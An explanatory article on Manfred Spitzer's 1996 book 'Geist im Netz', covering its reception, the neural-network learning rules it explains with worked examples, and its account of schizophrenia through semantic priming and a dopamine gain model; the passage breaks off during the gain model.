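# Manfred Spitzer's "Geist im Netz" (1996): neural networks as models of learning and mental illness

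## What kind of book is "Geist im Netz", and how was it received?

*Geist im Netz* (1996) is a book for general readers about artificial neural networks by the German psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer. These networks are computer models made of many simple units that work loosely like nerve cells. The book's subtitle translates as "models for learning, thinking and acting". Spitzer explained how the networks work, argued that the brain works on similar principles, and used the networks to interpret child development, language, ageing and mental illness, especially schizophrenia. MIT Press published the English edition, *The Mind within the Net*, in 1999.

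Spitzer was in his late thirties when the book came out. He had studied medicine, philosophy and psychology in Freiburg and qualified as a university lecturer in psychiatry in 1989. According to his agency, the London Speaker Bureau, he spent seven years as a senior physician at Heidelberg's university psychiatric clinic and made repeated visits to the United States, including as a visiting professor at Harvard and Oregon. He took the chair of psychiatry at Ulm in 1997, the year after the book. His research at the time concerned language in schizophrenia, especially formal thought disorder, a disturbance in how a patient's thoughts connect rather than in their content.

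That research explains why a psychiatrist would write a book about computer models. By the 1990s psychiatry had careful descriptions of symptoms and a fast-growing biology of nerve cells, but very little to connect them. An *American Journal of Psychiatry* review of *Fundamentals of Neural Network Modeling*, a collection of papers from the same period, gave the example that nobody knew how to connect a subtype of dopamine receptor to a psychiatric symptom. Neural networks looked like a possible link, since one can describe them both as cells passing signals and as systems that recognise, remember and make mistakes.

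### Networks and stored rules

Connectionism explains mental abilities using networks of simple units that learn by changing the strength of their connections. In *The Mind within the Net*, Spitzer begins his account of it with the nerve cell. At rest, the cell has an electrical potential of about seventy millivolts across its membrane. If incoming signals reduce that potential by about twenty millivolts, the cell fires a brief pulse, which is always the same size. A typical neuron in the human cortex receives between a thousand and ten thousand fibres, each ending at a synapse, and some synapses transmit signals better than others.

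An artificial neuron keeps the arithmetic of this and drops the chemistry. Each input is a 1 (a pulse arrives) or a 0 (none does). Each connection has a synaptic weight, a number that Spitzer sets between −1 and +1, with negative numbers for connections that inhibit. The neuron multiplies every input *x* by its weight *w*, adds up the products, and fires if the sum passes a threshold *θ*:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > *θ*

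(In real neurons the threshold is a matter of probability, so the step becomes an S-shaped curve. Nothing in the example below depends on it.)

Spitzer's first example has two layers of three neurons. The input neurons stand for a tiny retina, and the output neurons trigger flight, eating and digestion. Every input neuron connects to every output neuron, and the threshold is 0.8 throughout. The animal has to tell three patterns apart. Pattern A activates the top and bottom input neurons, pattern B all three, and pattern C only the middle one. The flight neuron has weights of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so for pattern A its sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, and it fires. The sums for all nine cases are these:

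| Pattern | Active inputs | Flight | Eating | Digestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | top and bottom | **1.0** | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| B | all three | 0.5 | **0.9** | 0.4 |
| C | middle | −0.5 | 0.3 | **1.0** |

Only one sum in each row passes 0.8, so each pattern sets off exactly one behaviour.

A conventional computer would do the same job by following stored instructions, such as "If the middle neuron is off, choose flight; if it is on, look at the top neuron." This is easy for three pixels, but Spitzer estimates that such a program would need several pages of code to tell apart all the characters on a grid of five by seven points, and a book's worth to recognise faces. A neuron takes several milliseconds to switch, so a brain that worked through thousands of these instructions one after another would need seconds or minutes to recognise a face. Because people do it in a fraction of a second,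 Spitzer concludes that the brain must process the parts of the pattern at the same time, as the little network does.

Spitzer's second conclusion, which matters more for the rest of the book, is that the network contains no rules. An observer can describe its behaviour with a rule ("if the middle neuron is off, flee"), but the network stores information only in its weights. He thinks that in people's heads, too, activity flows through weighted connections, and that the rules of grammar or thought are descriptions someone makes afterwards.

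The timing argument is evidence against a brain that executes a long program one step at a time, but it doesn't establish Spitzer's conclusion, because many neurons working in parallel could still jointly carry out something that deserves to be called a rule. Some critics of connectionism made this point, arguing that networks might be the hardware on which the brain runs its symbols. Spitzer is also quick to credit networks with robustness, which his toy example lacks. Pattern B passes the threshold by only 0.1, so a small fault in one weight would be enough to break it. The tolerance of damage he describes comes from spreading the work over a great many units.

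Spitzer was more careful about what a simulation can prove. He wrote that a model behaving like a nervous system "cannot be taken as proof" that nervous systems work the same way. A model provides a candidate principle and, unlike a theory in words, can be changed to see what happens. The main attraction for a clinician was being able to delete neurons, cut connections or raise the load, and then check whether patients with damaged brains make the same errors as the damaged model.

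### The field in 1996, and its German readers

None of these techniques was new. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of idealised neurons in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt published a network that learned, the perceptron, in 1958. Interest collapsed around 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what simple perceptrons cannot do. The standard example is the "exclusive or", where a neuron should fire if one of two inputs is active but not if both are. No pair of weights achieves this, because if each input alone is enough to pass a positive threshold, both together are too. The remedy is a hidden layer, a set of neurons between input and output that can form intermediate categories, but for a long time most researchers had no good way to train one. Artificial intelligence researchers turned to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, which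 did well on well-defined problems such as chess or mathematical proof but badly on common sense and ordinary language.

The revival came in the 1980s, and its central text was *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), two volumes by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group. The volumes describe methods for training networks with hidden layers and apply them to memory, perception and language. Within a few years, the linguist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, among others, attacked connectionism. By 1996 it was established in American cognitive science but still disputed there.

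In the foreword to *Künstliche Intelligenz*, his 2023 book on AI, Spitzer described his own part modestly. He recalled that he had begun working with neural networks more than thirty years earlier, when the models had a few dozen neurons. *Geist im Netz*, his first book for a general audience, summarised research, mainly from the United States, that was "largely unknown" to German readers. He named the psychiatrists who had preceded him: Ralph Hoffman at Yale, who linked networks to hallucinations in 1988, and David Servan-Schreiber and Jonathan Cohen in Pittsburgh, who linked them to formal thought disorder in 1990. He dedicated the 2023 book to Manfred Neumann, who had taught him about networks. He wrote that he saw networks as a tool for understanding the brain and had never dreamt that they would become the business model of the world's richest companies.

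This is a recollection from 27 years later, but most of it is accurate. Readers of English did have popular accounts by 1996. Kirkus Reviews (1989) had welcomed William Allman's book on the connectionists as an update on their recent work, and Danny Yee (1996), reviewing Paul Churchland's *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul*, expected it to become "the classic popular account". Churchland's book came out a year before Spitzer's and covers many of the same topics, from vector coding (describing a pattern of activity as a list of numbers) to networks with feedback. Spitzer cites it as a source for one of his examples, the reading machine NETtalk.

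"Largely unknown" slightly overstates how unfamiliar neural networks were in Germany, though. In November 1993 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reviewed Søren Brunak and Benny Lautrup's *Neuronale Netze*, published in Munich that year, so newspaper readers could have heard of them. But the phrase "the next computer revolution" in that book's subtitle suggests it was about machines. German books that used networks to explain children's learning, dementia and delusion were rarer, and Spitzer probably meant that this use of networks was largely unknown.

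### Three parts, and where the weight falls

According to its table of contents, *Geist im Netz* has an introduction, eleven chapters in three parts, and a glossary. Part I, on foundations, covers the artificial neuron, learning, and the coding of information as vectors. Part II covers the principles by which larger networks function, with a chapter each on maps in the cortex, hidden layers, neuroplasticity (the change of the brain's connections and maps through use, injury or learning) and feedback. Part III, on applications, covers how networks store knowledge, how they represent the meanings of words, and what goes wrong in mental illness, and ends with a chapter of broader reflections.

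The longest chapter, well above the average at about 45 pages, is "Der kranke Geist" ("The Disordered Mind"), which is almost entirely about schizophrenia. The next longest, at 43 pages, is the chapter before it, on semantic networks (networks of associated words). Spitzer did his own research on both subjects, and the two chapters fill roughly a quarter of the main text. Illness also comes up well before the applications in Part III. There are sections on autism in the chapter on hidden layers, on phantom limbs in the one on neuroplasticity and on hearing voices in the one on feedback. Every chapter of Part II except the one on maps discusses patients.

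Spitzer also wrote for parents and teachers. One section is about why children play, another relates the learning constant (the number that sets how far each experience changes the weights) to a person's age, and the final chapter includes "What is good for children" and closes with "Instructions for use for your brain". The headings are cheerful throughout. A calculation of how much information the human genome can hold is headed "Beethoven, Karajan, Sony and the human genome" because Spitzer compares the genome's capacity with that of a compact disc.

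The book was still in print in 2000, when Spektrum Akademischer Verlag issued a printing in Heidelberg and Berlin. It has the same 385 pages as the first edition, which suggests a reprint rather than a revision. The English hardcover appeared in April 1999 and the paperback in February 2000. The English edition keeps the twelve chapters in their original order and leaves some time references unchanged. For example, Spitzer still places Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 experiment on English verbs "about a decade ago".

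### What the reviewers made of it

The reviewers agreed that Spitzer wrote clearly. Publishers Weekly (1999) recommended the book to lay readers for its easy diagrams and practical glossary, and credited him with not reducing the mind to a mechanism and with keeping the differences between people and machines in view. The Czech reviewer Josef Maňák, writing about the 2000 German printing, also valued its accessibility, "without complicated mathematical apparatus", and thought the book useful to schools, old people's homes, politicians and managers. Among specialist journals, *Psychological Medicine* (2001) carried a review, and J. W. Deutsch (2001) gave the book four pages in *Neuropsychoanalysis*.

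Reviewers were less impressed by the book's originality. The fullest assessment by a specialist is the *American Journal of Psychiatry* review of *The Mind Within the Net* (2000). The reviewer lists the principles Spitzer explains, which are that many neurons compute at once, that a network represents information as a pattern across many neurons rather than in single ones, and that learning proceeds by small adjustments of the weights. The reviewer then writes, "These topics have been covered elsewhere", citing *Parallel Distributed Processing*, but considers the book unique in combining cognitive psychology, animal physiology, brain imaging and computer simulation into one readable story.

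The passages that this reviewer singled out as impressive support that, because nearly all of them report other people's research. One covers Jeffrey Elman's simulation of how a network learns syntax, which the book compares with how children learn to talk. Another describes a simulation by Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues, which suggests that cells in the primary visual cortex mainly reconstruct three-dimensional shapes from shading, whereas David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's classic experiments had made them look like detectors of edges and bars. A third covers Michael Merzenich's work on how the cortex reorganises itself in monkeys and in people with cochlear implants. Spitzer had the strongest claim to a contribution of his own in his studies of word meaning in schizophrenia, but the reviewer gives them only one sentence, which describes them without judging them.

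Sejnowski, who had helped to build NETtalk and was among the leading figures in the field, reviewed the book for *Nature*, and publishers have quoted one line of his review ever since. AbeBooks prints it with ellipses at both ends: Spitzer "has written a highly readable introduction to 'traditional' neural-net models". Publishers pick such extracts to sell the book, so the praise counts for little. The word "traditional" is more informative, because nobody would choose it for a blurb if the review had a warmer sentence without it. By putting it in quotation marks, Sejnowski presumably meant that by 1999 there were newer kinds of model, which a text from the mid-1990s did not cover. In the *Daily Telegraph* extract that usually accompanies the line, Paul Fisher calls Spitzer's a sane and discriminating voice on brain research, but he doesn't address whether the models are right.

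The general reviewers were less careful than the specialist about whether language ability is innate. Publishers Weekly reported that recent work "gainsays" the theory of a deep-seated universal capacity for language. Maňák went further, writing that neural networks confirm, against Noam Chomsky, that linguistic competence is not innate and that children build it up by imitation and practice. The experiment behind this is Rumelhart and McClelland's network, which learned English past tenses from examples. In the chapter itself, Spitzer makes the narrower claim that the network shows a system can produce rule-governed language without storing the rule. A child could fit that description and still be born with strong predispositions towards some grammars over others. Spitzer also mentions, in half a sentence, that Pinker and others had criticised details of the model, which neither reviewer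 reported.

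## How does the book explain learning with neural networks?

The small network that distinguishes three patterns works because Spitzer chose its weights by hand. The third chapter of *Geist im Netz*, "Lernen" ("Learning"), covers how a network could find suitable weights through experience. Later chapters add networks that learn without a teacher, have a hidden layer, or have a memory of what came before.

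### Association and correction

The chapter starts from an idea that the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb published in 1949: if one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. With *x* for the activity of the sending neuron, *y* for the activity of the receiving neuron and *η* for the learning constant, the weight changes by

Δ*w* = *η* · *x* · *y*

If activities are 0 or 1, the weight grows by *η* whenever both neurons are active and otherwise stays the same. Spitzer also discusses glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. One kind of glutamate receptor opens fully only when a signal reaches a cell that is already excited, so it detects the joint activity on which Hebb's rule is based.

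A single coincidence changes very little. In a later lecture, *Wie lernt das Gehirn*, Spitzer compared the brain to a park under fresh snow. The wind covers the tracks of individual walkers, but by evening many walkers have worn a path between the mulled-wine stall and the toilets.

Hebb's rule registers what occurs together, but it has no way of using the information that a response was wrong, and in this simple form the weights can only grow. The chapter's section on guided learning therefore brings in a teacher, who supplies the correct output *t*. The weight change is now the learning constant times the error times the input:

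Δ*w* = *η* · (*t* − *y*) · *x*

The flight neuron from Spitzer's first example illustrates how this works, though the numbers here are not Spitzer's. The neuron should fire for pattern A (top and bottom inputs) but not for B (all three) or C (the middle one). Its threshold is 0.8, its weights start at zero, and *η* is 0.25.

| Pattern shown | Sum | Error | New weights (top, middle, bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|
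| A | 0 | +1 | 0.25, 0, 0.25 |
| A | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| B | 1.0 | −1 | 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 |
| A | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5, −0.25, 0.5 |

After four corrections the sums are 1.0 for A, 0.75 for B and −0.25 for C, so the neuron fires only for A. The third correction undid part of what the neuron had learned about A. This is normal, and it is why the size of each step matters.

### Fast children and precise adults

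Spitzer gives the size of the step its own section, "Learning constant and age". His point is easiest to see when the thing to learn is an average. Suppose someone is estimating the typical weight of a kind of tomato, which is really 100 grams, and begins with a guess of 50. After each tomato, the estimate moves towards the observed weight by a fraction *η* of the difference. (This example too is an illustration and doesn't come from the book.)

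| Tomato (g) | Estimate with *η* = 0.5 | Estimate with *η* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 85.0 | 57.0 |
| 80 | 82.5 | 59.3 |
| 110 | 96.3 | 64.4 |
| 90 | 93.1 | 66.9 |
| 130 | 111.6 | 73.2 |
| 70 | 90.8 | 72.9 |

The fast learner is within four grams after three tomatoes, while the slow learner is still 27 grams out after six. But the fast learner's estimate keeps fluctuating. If both estimates were exactly 100 grams and the next tomato weighed 140, the fast learner's estimate would jump to 120 and the slow learner's would rise to 104. In the long run, if the tomatoes' weights vary independently, the typical error is about 58% of their spread with the large constant and 23% with the small one.

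A good learner would therefore begin with a large constant and reduce it. Spitzer proposes that people do this as they age. In *Langsam, aber sicher*, an article for adult educators, Spitzer (2003) writes that older people and animals learn more slowly and for this reason form more precise representations of the true values. A child who knows nothing needs to become roughly right quickly, while an adult who is already roughly right has more to lose from overreacting.

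There is some evidence that slower learning in old age can be useful. In one experiment, older adults learned the probabilities in a sequence more slowly than younger ones but eventually reached more stable and accurate estimates. However, a small learning constant is an advantage only while conditions stay the same, because a slow learner takes longer to correct its estimates after a change.

People also don't seem to have one constant that falls with age. TU Dresden (2016) described research in which younger adults learned faster when they were uncertain, when an outcome surprised them, or when the situation was likely to change. The psychologists traced the difference in older adults to an insufficient representation of uncertainty. Children don't always behave as a large constant would predict either. Bruckner (2020) noted that they, like older adults, often stick to their previous choices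 when a better option is available. Spitzer's arithmetic is right, but it explains why a learner would want to adjust the constant, and age is only one thing that could affect it.

### The past-tense network

Spitzer's main example of what slow learning can achieve, given a chapter earlier, is Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network for English past tenses. The network received the sound of a verb's stem and had to produce the sound of its past tense. In *Wissen und Können*, Spitzer (2007) reprints the learning curve from page 32 of *Geist im Netz* and compares it with the development of children.

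Children begin with a few common irregular verbs, which they get right by imitation. Then they pick up the regular ending and apply it everywhere. German children say "laufte" or "singte", and sometimes "sangte", which combines the irregular vowel with the regular ending. Later they master the rule and its exceptions. The network follows a similar pattern. It gets steadily better at regular verbs, while on irregular verbs it improves, gets worse for a while and then recovers. Spitzer calls this a strong argument that children and networks learn in similar ways, since nothing else would explain the resemblance.

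In 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince had offered another explanation for the dip. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more at once, most of them regular. Pinker and Prince argued that this sudden change in the training material caused the dip, and that children's experience contains no such change. They also pointed out that a network that receives only sounds can't give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses, and that this network produced some forms no child would, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". The dip turned out to be shallow in children. Gary Marcus and colleagues (1992) examined more than 11,000 irregular past-tense forms from 83 children and found a median error rate of only 2.5%.

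Connectionists answered with better networks. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell (2018) trained a modern type of network on a realistic set of verbs, without the staged vocabulary, and it learned nearly all of them, including the exceptions. This answered most of the complaints about what such a network can do, but it gave less support to the claim about children. Maria Corkery and colleagues (2019) retrained the same kind of network from different random starting weights and found that its outputs for made-up verbs varied from run to run and matched people's answers less well than those of an older rule-based model.

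As of 2026, large language models (very large networks trained on text to predict words) inflect verbs fluently, but how they do it is an open question. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2025) had one such model choose between noun endings like "-ity" and "-ness" for made-up adjectives. Where English usage varies, analogy with stored examples predicted the model's choices better than rules did. This supports Spitzer's view that regular behaviour doesn't require a stored rule, though children might not work by analogy even if language models do. Spitzer's stronger argument, that nothing else explains the resemblance between networks and children, fails because Pinker and Prince offered another explanation.

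Spitzer was inconsistent about whether speakers follow rules. *Wissen und Können* states flatly that we follow no rules when we speak. In *Wie lernt das Gehirn*, Spitzer told the audience that people can inflect invented verbs only if they have in their heads a general rule "that you follow". A listener objected that he was confusing mastering a rule with knowing that one masters it. Spitzer replied by distinguishing implicit from explicit rules. The distinction is sensible, but an implicit rule in the head is close to what his critics had been defending.

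### Maps without a teacher

The past-tense network needs someone to supply the right answer every time. Chapter 5 turns to a network that doesn't, the self-organising feature map of the Finnish engineer Teuvo Kohonen. Its neurons lie in a row or on a sheet, and each has a list of weights as long as the input. When an input **x** arrives, the neuron whose weights are most similar to it wins. Then the winner and its neighbours shift their weights towards the input:

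Δ**w**ᵢ = *η* · *h*ᵢ · (**x** − **w**ᵢ)

The factor *h*ᵢ is 1 for the winner and falls towards 0 with distance from the winner on the sheet. The learning constant and the neighbourhood both shrink during training.

Suppose three neurons in a row have weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with a learning constant of 0.5 and a factor of 0.5 for direct neighbours. If the input is 0.9, the third neuron wins and the weights become 0.4, 0.6 and 0.75. If the next input is 0.1, the first neuron wins and the weights become 0.25, 0.475 and 0.75. The weights now cover a wider range of possible inputs and are still in the same order. The formula is the same as the tomato rule, except that each neuron now estimates the average of the inputs in its own neighbourhood.

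In the lecture, Spitzer emphasised that similar inputs lie side by side on the finished map and that frequent inputs take up a lot of space. The cortex contains maps like this. Its area for touch has much more room for the tongue than for the back, so a person can tell two pen tips apart at four millimetres on the tongue but may feel only one when they are seven centimetres apart on the back. The biological example in *Geist im Netz* is the hearing cortex of the bat, and later chapters use such maps to interpret phantom limbs and word meanings.

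In the lecture, Spitzer uses the principle to explain why the hand's area in the cortex borders on the face's. The hands of a foetus lie against its face, so one bump stimulates both. He presents this hypothesis as established. Chemical gradients guide growing nerve fibres to roughly the right places in many of the brain's maps, and they can do so before there is much experience to learn from. Kohonen's rule explains more convincingly how experience refines a map and shifts its borders than how the map gets its layout.

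### What a hidden layer adds

Chapter 6 returns to the "exclusive or" task, in which a neuron must fire for either input alone but not for both. A simple perceptron cannot learn this, however long it trains, because no pair of weights produces the right output. Adding one hidden neuron is enough to solve it. In the version that Spitzer printed in 2023, both inputs connect to the hidden neuron and directly to the output neuron, and all these connections have a weight of +1. The hidden neuron has a threshold of 1.5 and the output neuron has a threshold of 0.5. The connection from the hidden neuron to the output neuron has a weight of −2.

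| Inputs | Sum at hidden neuron | Hidden neuron | Sum at output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | silent | 0 | silent |
| 1, 0 | 1 | silent | 1 | **fires** |
| 0, 1 | 1 | silent | 1 | **fires** |
| 1, 1 | 2 | fires | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | silent |

The hidden neuron now fires only when both inputs are active, so it represents a category that neither input represents alone. The output neuron can then treat this case as an exception.

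Here, too, someone chose the weights by hand, and the correction rule from chapter 3 can't find them. It needs to know the error of each neuron, and while the teacher knows what the output should have been, nobody knows what the hidden neuron should have done. Rumelhart (1986) and his colleagues Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams solved this with what they called the generalised delta rule, now better known as backpropagation. (Their chapter illustrates the "exclusive or" with the same network and the same numbers.) The procedure computes the errors at the output and passes them backwards through the connections, so that each hidden neuron *j* gets a share of the blame:

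error*ⱼ* = *f*′(*s*ⱼ) · Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ · error*ₖ*

Here *w*ⱼₖ is the weight from hidden neuron *j* to output neuron *k*, and *f*′(*s*ⱼ) is the slope of the hidden neuron's activation curve at its current sum. These networks use the S-shaped curve because a hard threshold has no useful slope. The output errors also include a slope factor. Suppose an output neuron should have been more active and has an error of +0.3. A hidden neuron that inhibits it with a weight of −2 gets an error of −0.6 times the slope, so its incoming weights change to make it less active next time. Each weight changes by the same rule as before, the learning constant times the error times the input.

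### Little Red Riding Hood

Jones and Hoskins (1987), in *Back Propagation*, published in the computer magazine *BYTE*, demonstrated learning in a neural network with a fairy tale. Josiah Hoskins also wrote a version of the demonstration for home computers. The inputs are features of whoever Little Red Riding Hood meets, and the outputs are things she can do. If the stranger has big ears, big eyes and big teeth, it is the wolf, and she should scream, run away and look for the woodcutter. If the stranger has big eyes and is kindly and wrinkled, it is her grandmother, and she should approach her, offer her food and kiss her on the cheek. If the stranger has big ears and is kindly and handsome, it is the woodcutter, and she should approach him, offer him food and flirt with him.

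Spitzer used a version with three hidden neurons in 2023. Training tends to turn them into detectors for the three characters, although the teacher supplied only features and actions. With two hidden neurons, he writes, the network might with some luck form one neuron for approach and one for avoidance, but it couldn't then treat the grandmother differently from the woodcutter. The contents list of *Geist im Netz* doesn't mention the fairy tale, but Spitzer may well have used it in 1996 already, because a section on "abstraction and the formation of types" comes immediately after the "exclusive or", where the 2023 book puts the example.

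This example is an excellent illustration of how categories can arise without anyone naming them, but it doesn't show that a hidden layer is necessary. Big teeth occur only in the wolf, wrinkles only in the grandmother and good looks only in the woodcutter, so direct connections from features to actions would be enough. Two hidden neurons can also be enough, contrary to what Spitzer suggests, because one can detect the wolf and the other the grandmother, and if neither fires, it must be the woodcutter. Only the "exclusive or" proves that some tasks need a hidden layer.

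### Could a brain do this?

Rumelhart and his colleagues stressed that their procedure involves only local computations. This is true in a computer program but harder to achieve with nerve cells. Signals travel along a nerve fibre in one direction, yet a hidden neuron would need to receive the errors of the neurons it projects to, each multiplied by the strength of the synapse between them. Francis Crick, who had turned to brain research after co-discovering the structure of DNA, objected in *Nature* in 1989 that no such mechanism was known in real brains.

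One answer is that the backward route needn't be exact. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) sent errors back through fixed random weights, and their networks still learned, because the forward weights gradually adjusted until the random feedback became useful. Experimental support came later, when Valerio Francioni and colleagues (2023) trained mice to rotate a pattern on a screen by raising the activity of a few selected neurons and lowering that of a few others. Signals in the outer branches of these cells carried information about error and reward, and their sign depended on which way the cell had to change. The cortex can evidently give each of these neurons something like its own correction, which Crick had reason to doubt. As of 2026, it is still not known whether the cortex also passes such corrections back through many layers.

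This matters less for Spitzer's purposes than it may seem. If a trained hidden layer ends up resembling cells in the visual cortex, both may have reached a good solution to the same problem by different routes. The resemblance is then evidence of what the cells do, but little evidence of how they learned to do it. The arguments from age and from children's errors depend on the learning process itself, so they are more open to this objection.

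### Learning grammar by starting small

None of the networks described so far has a memory for order, but word order matters in a sentence. Chapter 8 introduces the networks of the American cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. At each step, an Elman network copies the activity of its hidden layer and feeds it back as additional input at the next step, so its response to a word depends on the words before it. Elman trained such a network to predict the next word in a sentence. In "boys who chase the dog see girls", the network has to retain the information that "boys" is plural through the clause "who chase the dog" to predict "see" rather than "sees".

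The network failed when it received complex sentences from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and added complex ones in stages. It also succeeded with the full mixture if he limited its memory, by wiping the fed-back activity after every third or fourth word and lengthening the interval during training. A network with a short memory can only learn from short stretches, and these contain the basic patterns that the rest builds on. Elman (1993) concluded that some networks work best, "and in some cases, only work at all", when they have to start small, and proposed that children benefit in the same way from a working memory that is still growing.

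*Geist im Netz* discusses this under the heading of how brain maturation and learning interact. The idea understandably appeals to Spitzer because it makes the slow maturing of a child's brain part of the reason children learn to speak so well, rather than a handicap.

But when Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999) repeated Elman's simulations, their networks learned well from complex sentences right away. Starting small usually made things worse, especially when the artificial language was more like English in how meaning restricts which words go together. They suspected that Elman's network had failed because he had given it unsuitable starting weights and training settings.

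Large language models have since learned grammar from text of mixed difficulty, so starting small is not necessary. But they train on far more text than any child hears, and starting small could still help a learner with less material. Since 2023 the BabyLM competition has tested such ideas by limiting models to at most 100 million words. In its first year many teams ordered the texts from easy to hard, mostly without success. Limiting memory looks more promising. Masato Mita and colleagues (2025) trained small models on speech to children, with a memory span that started short and then grew, and these models did better on grammar tests than models with a full span throughout. Elman's idea about the maturing brain has therefore held up better than his idea about starting with simple sentences, although a short early memory span is a modest advantage rather than a requirement.

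A different objection came from an experiment that Gary Marcus and colleagues published in 1999 as evidence against simple networks, including Elman's. Spitzer admired the experiment and describes it in *Wissen und Können*. Seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to syllables in one pattern, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". They then heard new syllables in the same pattern ("wu fe fe") or in another ("wu fe wu"), and 15 of the 16 infants attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern. Spitzer takes this as proof that infants extract general structure from examples, and goes straight on to the past-tense network. But a network like Elman's learns what follows "ga" or "li", which doesn't help it with "wu", a syllable that was not in its training. Other researchers got Elman-type networks to pass the test by giving them suitable earlier training. Today's language models continue such patterns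 easily, but they have a mechanism for retrieving and copying earlier items, which Elman's network lacked.

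## How does the book explain mental illness with neural networks?

Researchers can damage a working network and compare its errors with patients' symptoms. Spitzer applied this method mainly to schizophrenia, which he had also studied in his own reaction-time experiments.

### How far associations spread

In the theory behind those experiments, every word in memory is a node linked to related words. Reading "lemon" activates its node, and the activity spreads to "sour" and then, more weakly, to "sweet". The psychologist Brendan Maher had proposed that this process is too strong in schizophrenia, so that associations a healthy speaker would never notice intrude into speech. A patient may then keep changing the subject, sometimes because of a single word in the previous sentence. *Language abnormalities in schizophrenia*, a review from 2022, reports estimates that between 27% and 80% of patients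 have formal thought disorder, depending on the study and the stage of illness. Formal thought disorder also occurs in mood disorders.

To measure the spread, psychologists briefly show participants a word, the prime, on a screen, and then a string of letters. Participants press a key to indicate whether the letters form a word. People recognise "lime" faster after "lemon" than after "desk", an effect called semantic priming. Spitzer was interested in indirect semantic priming, where the prime is related to the second word only through an unspoken third, as "lemon" is to "sweet" through "sour". The second word has to follow the prime quickly, because after about half a second people begin to form conscious expectations about the next word.

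*Indirect semantic priming in schizophrenic patients* (Spitzer, 1993) compared patients with healthy people. When the letters followed the prime without a pause, an indirectly related prime did not help the healthy participants, while the patients showed a trend towards faster responses. With a pause of 500 milliseconds, the prime helped both groups. Activity apparently reached the distant word in both groups, but sooner in the patients.

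Spitzer's better-known study from the same year, in *Biological Psychiatry*, looked separately at patients with thought disorder. According to *Semantic Priming in Schizophrenia* (Barch, Cohen and colleagues, 1996), these patients showed more indirect priming than healthy people when the letters appeared 240 milliseconds after the start of the prime. They also showed more direct priming at both 240 and 700 milliseconds, but this difference was no longer significant once Spitzer's team adjusted for the patients' slower responses overall.

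### Did the finding hold up?

*Semantic priming in schizophrenia* (Pomarol-Clotet, Oh and colleagues, 2008) pooled 36 studies and expressed each result as an effect size *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Studies | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients and healthy people | 36 | 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.16 |
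| Patients with thought disorder and healthy people | 18 | 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.31 |
| Patients with and without thought disorder | 13 | 0.06 | −0.12 to 0.24 |
| Indirect priming: all patients and healthy people | 9 | 0.19 | 0.03 to 0.36 |
| Indirect priming: patients with thought disorder and healthy people | 6 | 0.56 | 0.31 to 0.80 |

The largest effect is the one Spitzer emphasised, although it comes from only six studies. The comparison in the third row is a problem for the theory. If excessive spreading causes thought disorder, patients with the symptom should differ from patients without it, but they hardly did in these 13 studies.

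The patients' slowness could also explain part of the effect. Suppose a patient takes 900 milliseconds to respond after an unrelated prime and 600 after a related one, while a healthy person takes 600 and 400. The patient saves 300 milliseconds and the healthy person 200, but both save a third of their time. Pomarol-Clotet and colleagues found that the slower the patients in a study were, the more priming they appeared to show.

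Two experiments make slowness a less likely explanation for patients' stronger indirect priming. Moritz, Woodward and colleagues (2003), in *Increased automatic spreading of activation in thought-disordered schizophrenic patients*, found more indirect priming in patients with thought disorder than in other patients or healthy people, and slowness did not account for the difference. Their participants read the words aloud, so the effect doesn't depend on deciding whether letters form a word. Kreher, Holcomb and colleagues, in *Neural evidence for faster and further automatic spreading activation*, recorded brain potentials instead of reaction times. Between 300 and 400 milliseconds after the second word appeared, indirect priming was stronger in patients with thought disorder than in those without.

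By contrast, in *Cognitive Substrates of Thought Disorder, II*, Aloia, Gourovitch and colleagues (1998) tested pairs of words from the same category, such as two fruits. Their nine most thought-disordered patients showed no priming and tended to respond more slowly after a closely related word. In *Semantic priming and schizotypal personality*, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Aguilera and Davies (2020) tested volunteers with milder, schizophrenia-like traits and found no link between disorganised thinking and priming. *Linguistic findings in persons with schizophrenia*, a 2023 review, calls the overall results inconclusive. Spitzer's specific finding, that indirect associations become active unusually early in patients with thought disorder, has held up better than the general idea that their associations are too strong.

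### Dopamine and the gain of a neuron

To explain why activity would spread too far, Spitzer turned to a model that David Servan-Schreiber, Harry Printz and Jonathan Cohen had published in *Science* in 1990. In this model, dopamine doesn't excite or inhibit a neuron by itself. It changes the neuron's gain *G*, which determines how steeply its output rises with its input:

output = 1 / (1 + exp(−*G* × input))

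Suppose a neuron receives an input of +2 when there is a signal and −2 when there is only noise.

| Input | Output at *G* = 1 | Output at *G* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 (signal) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −2 (noise) | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Difference | 0.76 | 0.46 |

Halving the gain makes the signal stand out less. This does no harm in a single neuron, because 0.73 is still easy to distinguish from 0.27, but it causes more errors when the output picks up new noise on its way to another neuron. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the receiving neuron uses a cut-off halfway between the two values, it will mistake one for the other about 10% of the time at full gain and 22% at half gain. Servan-Schreiber and his colleagues showed that raising the gain doesn't help a single unit detect signals but does help a chain of units.

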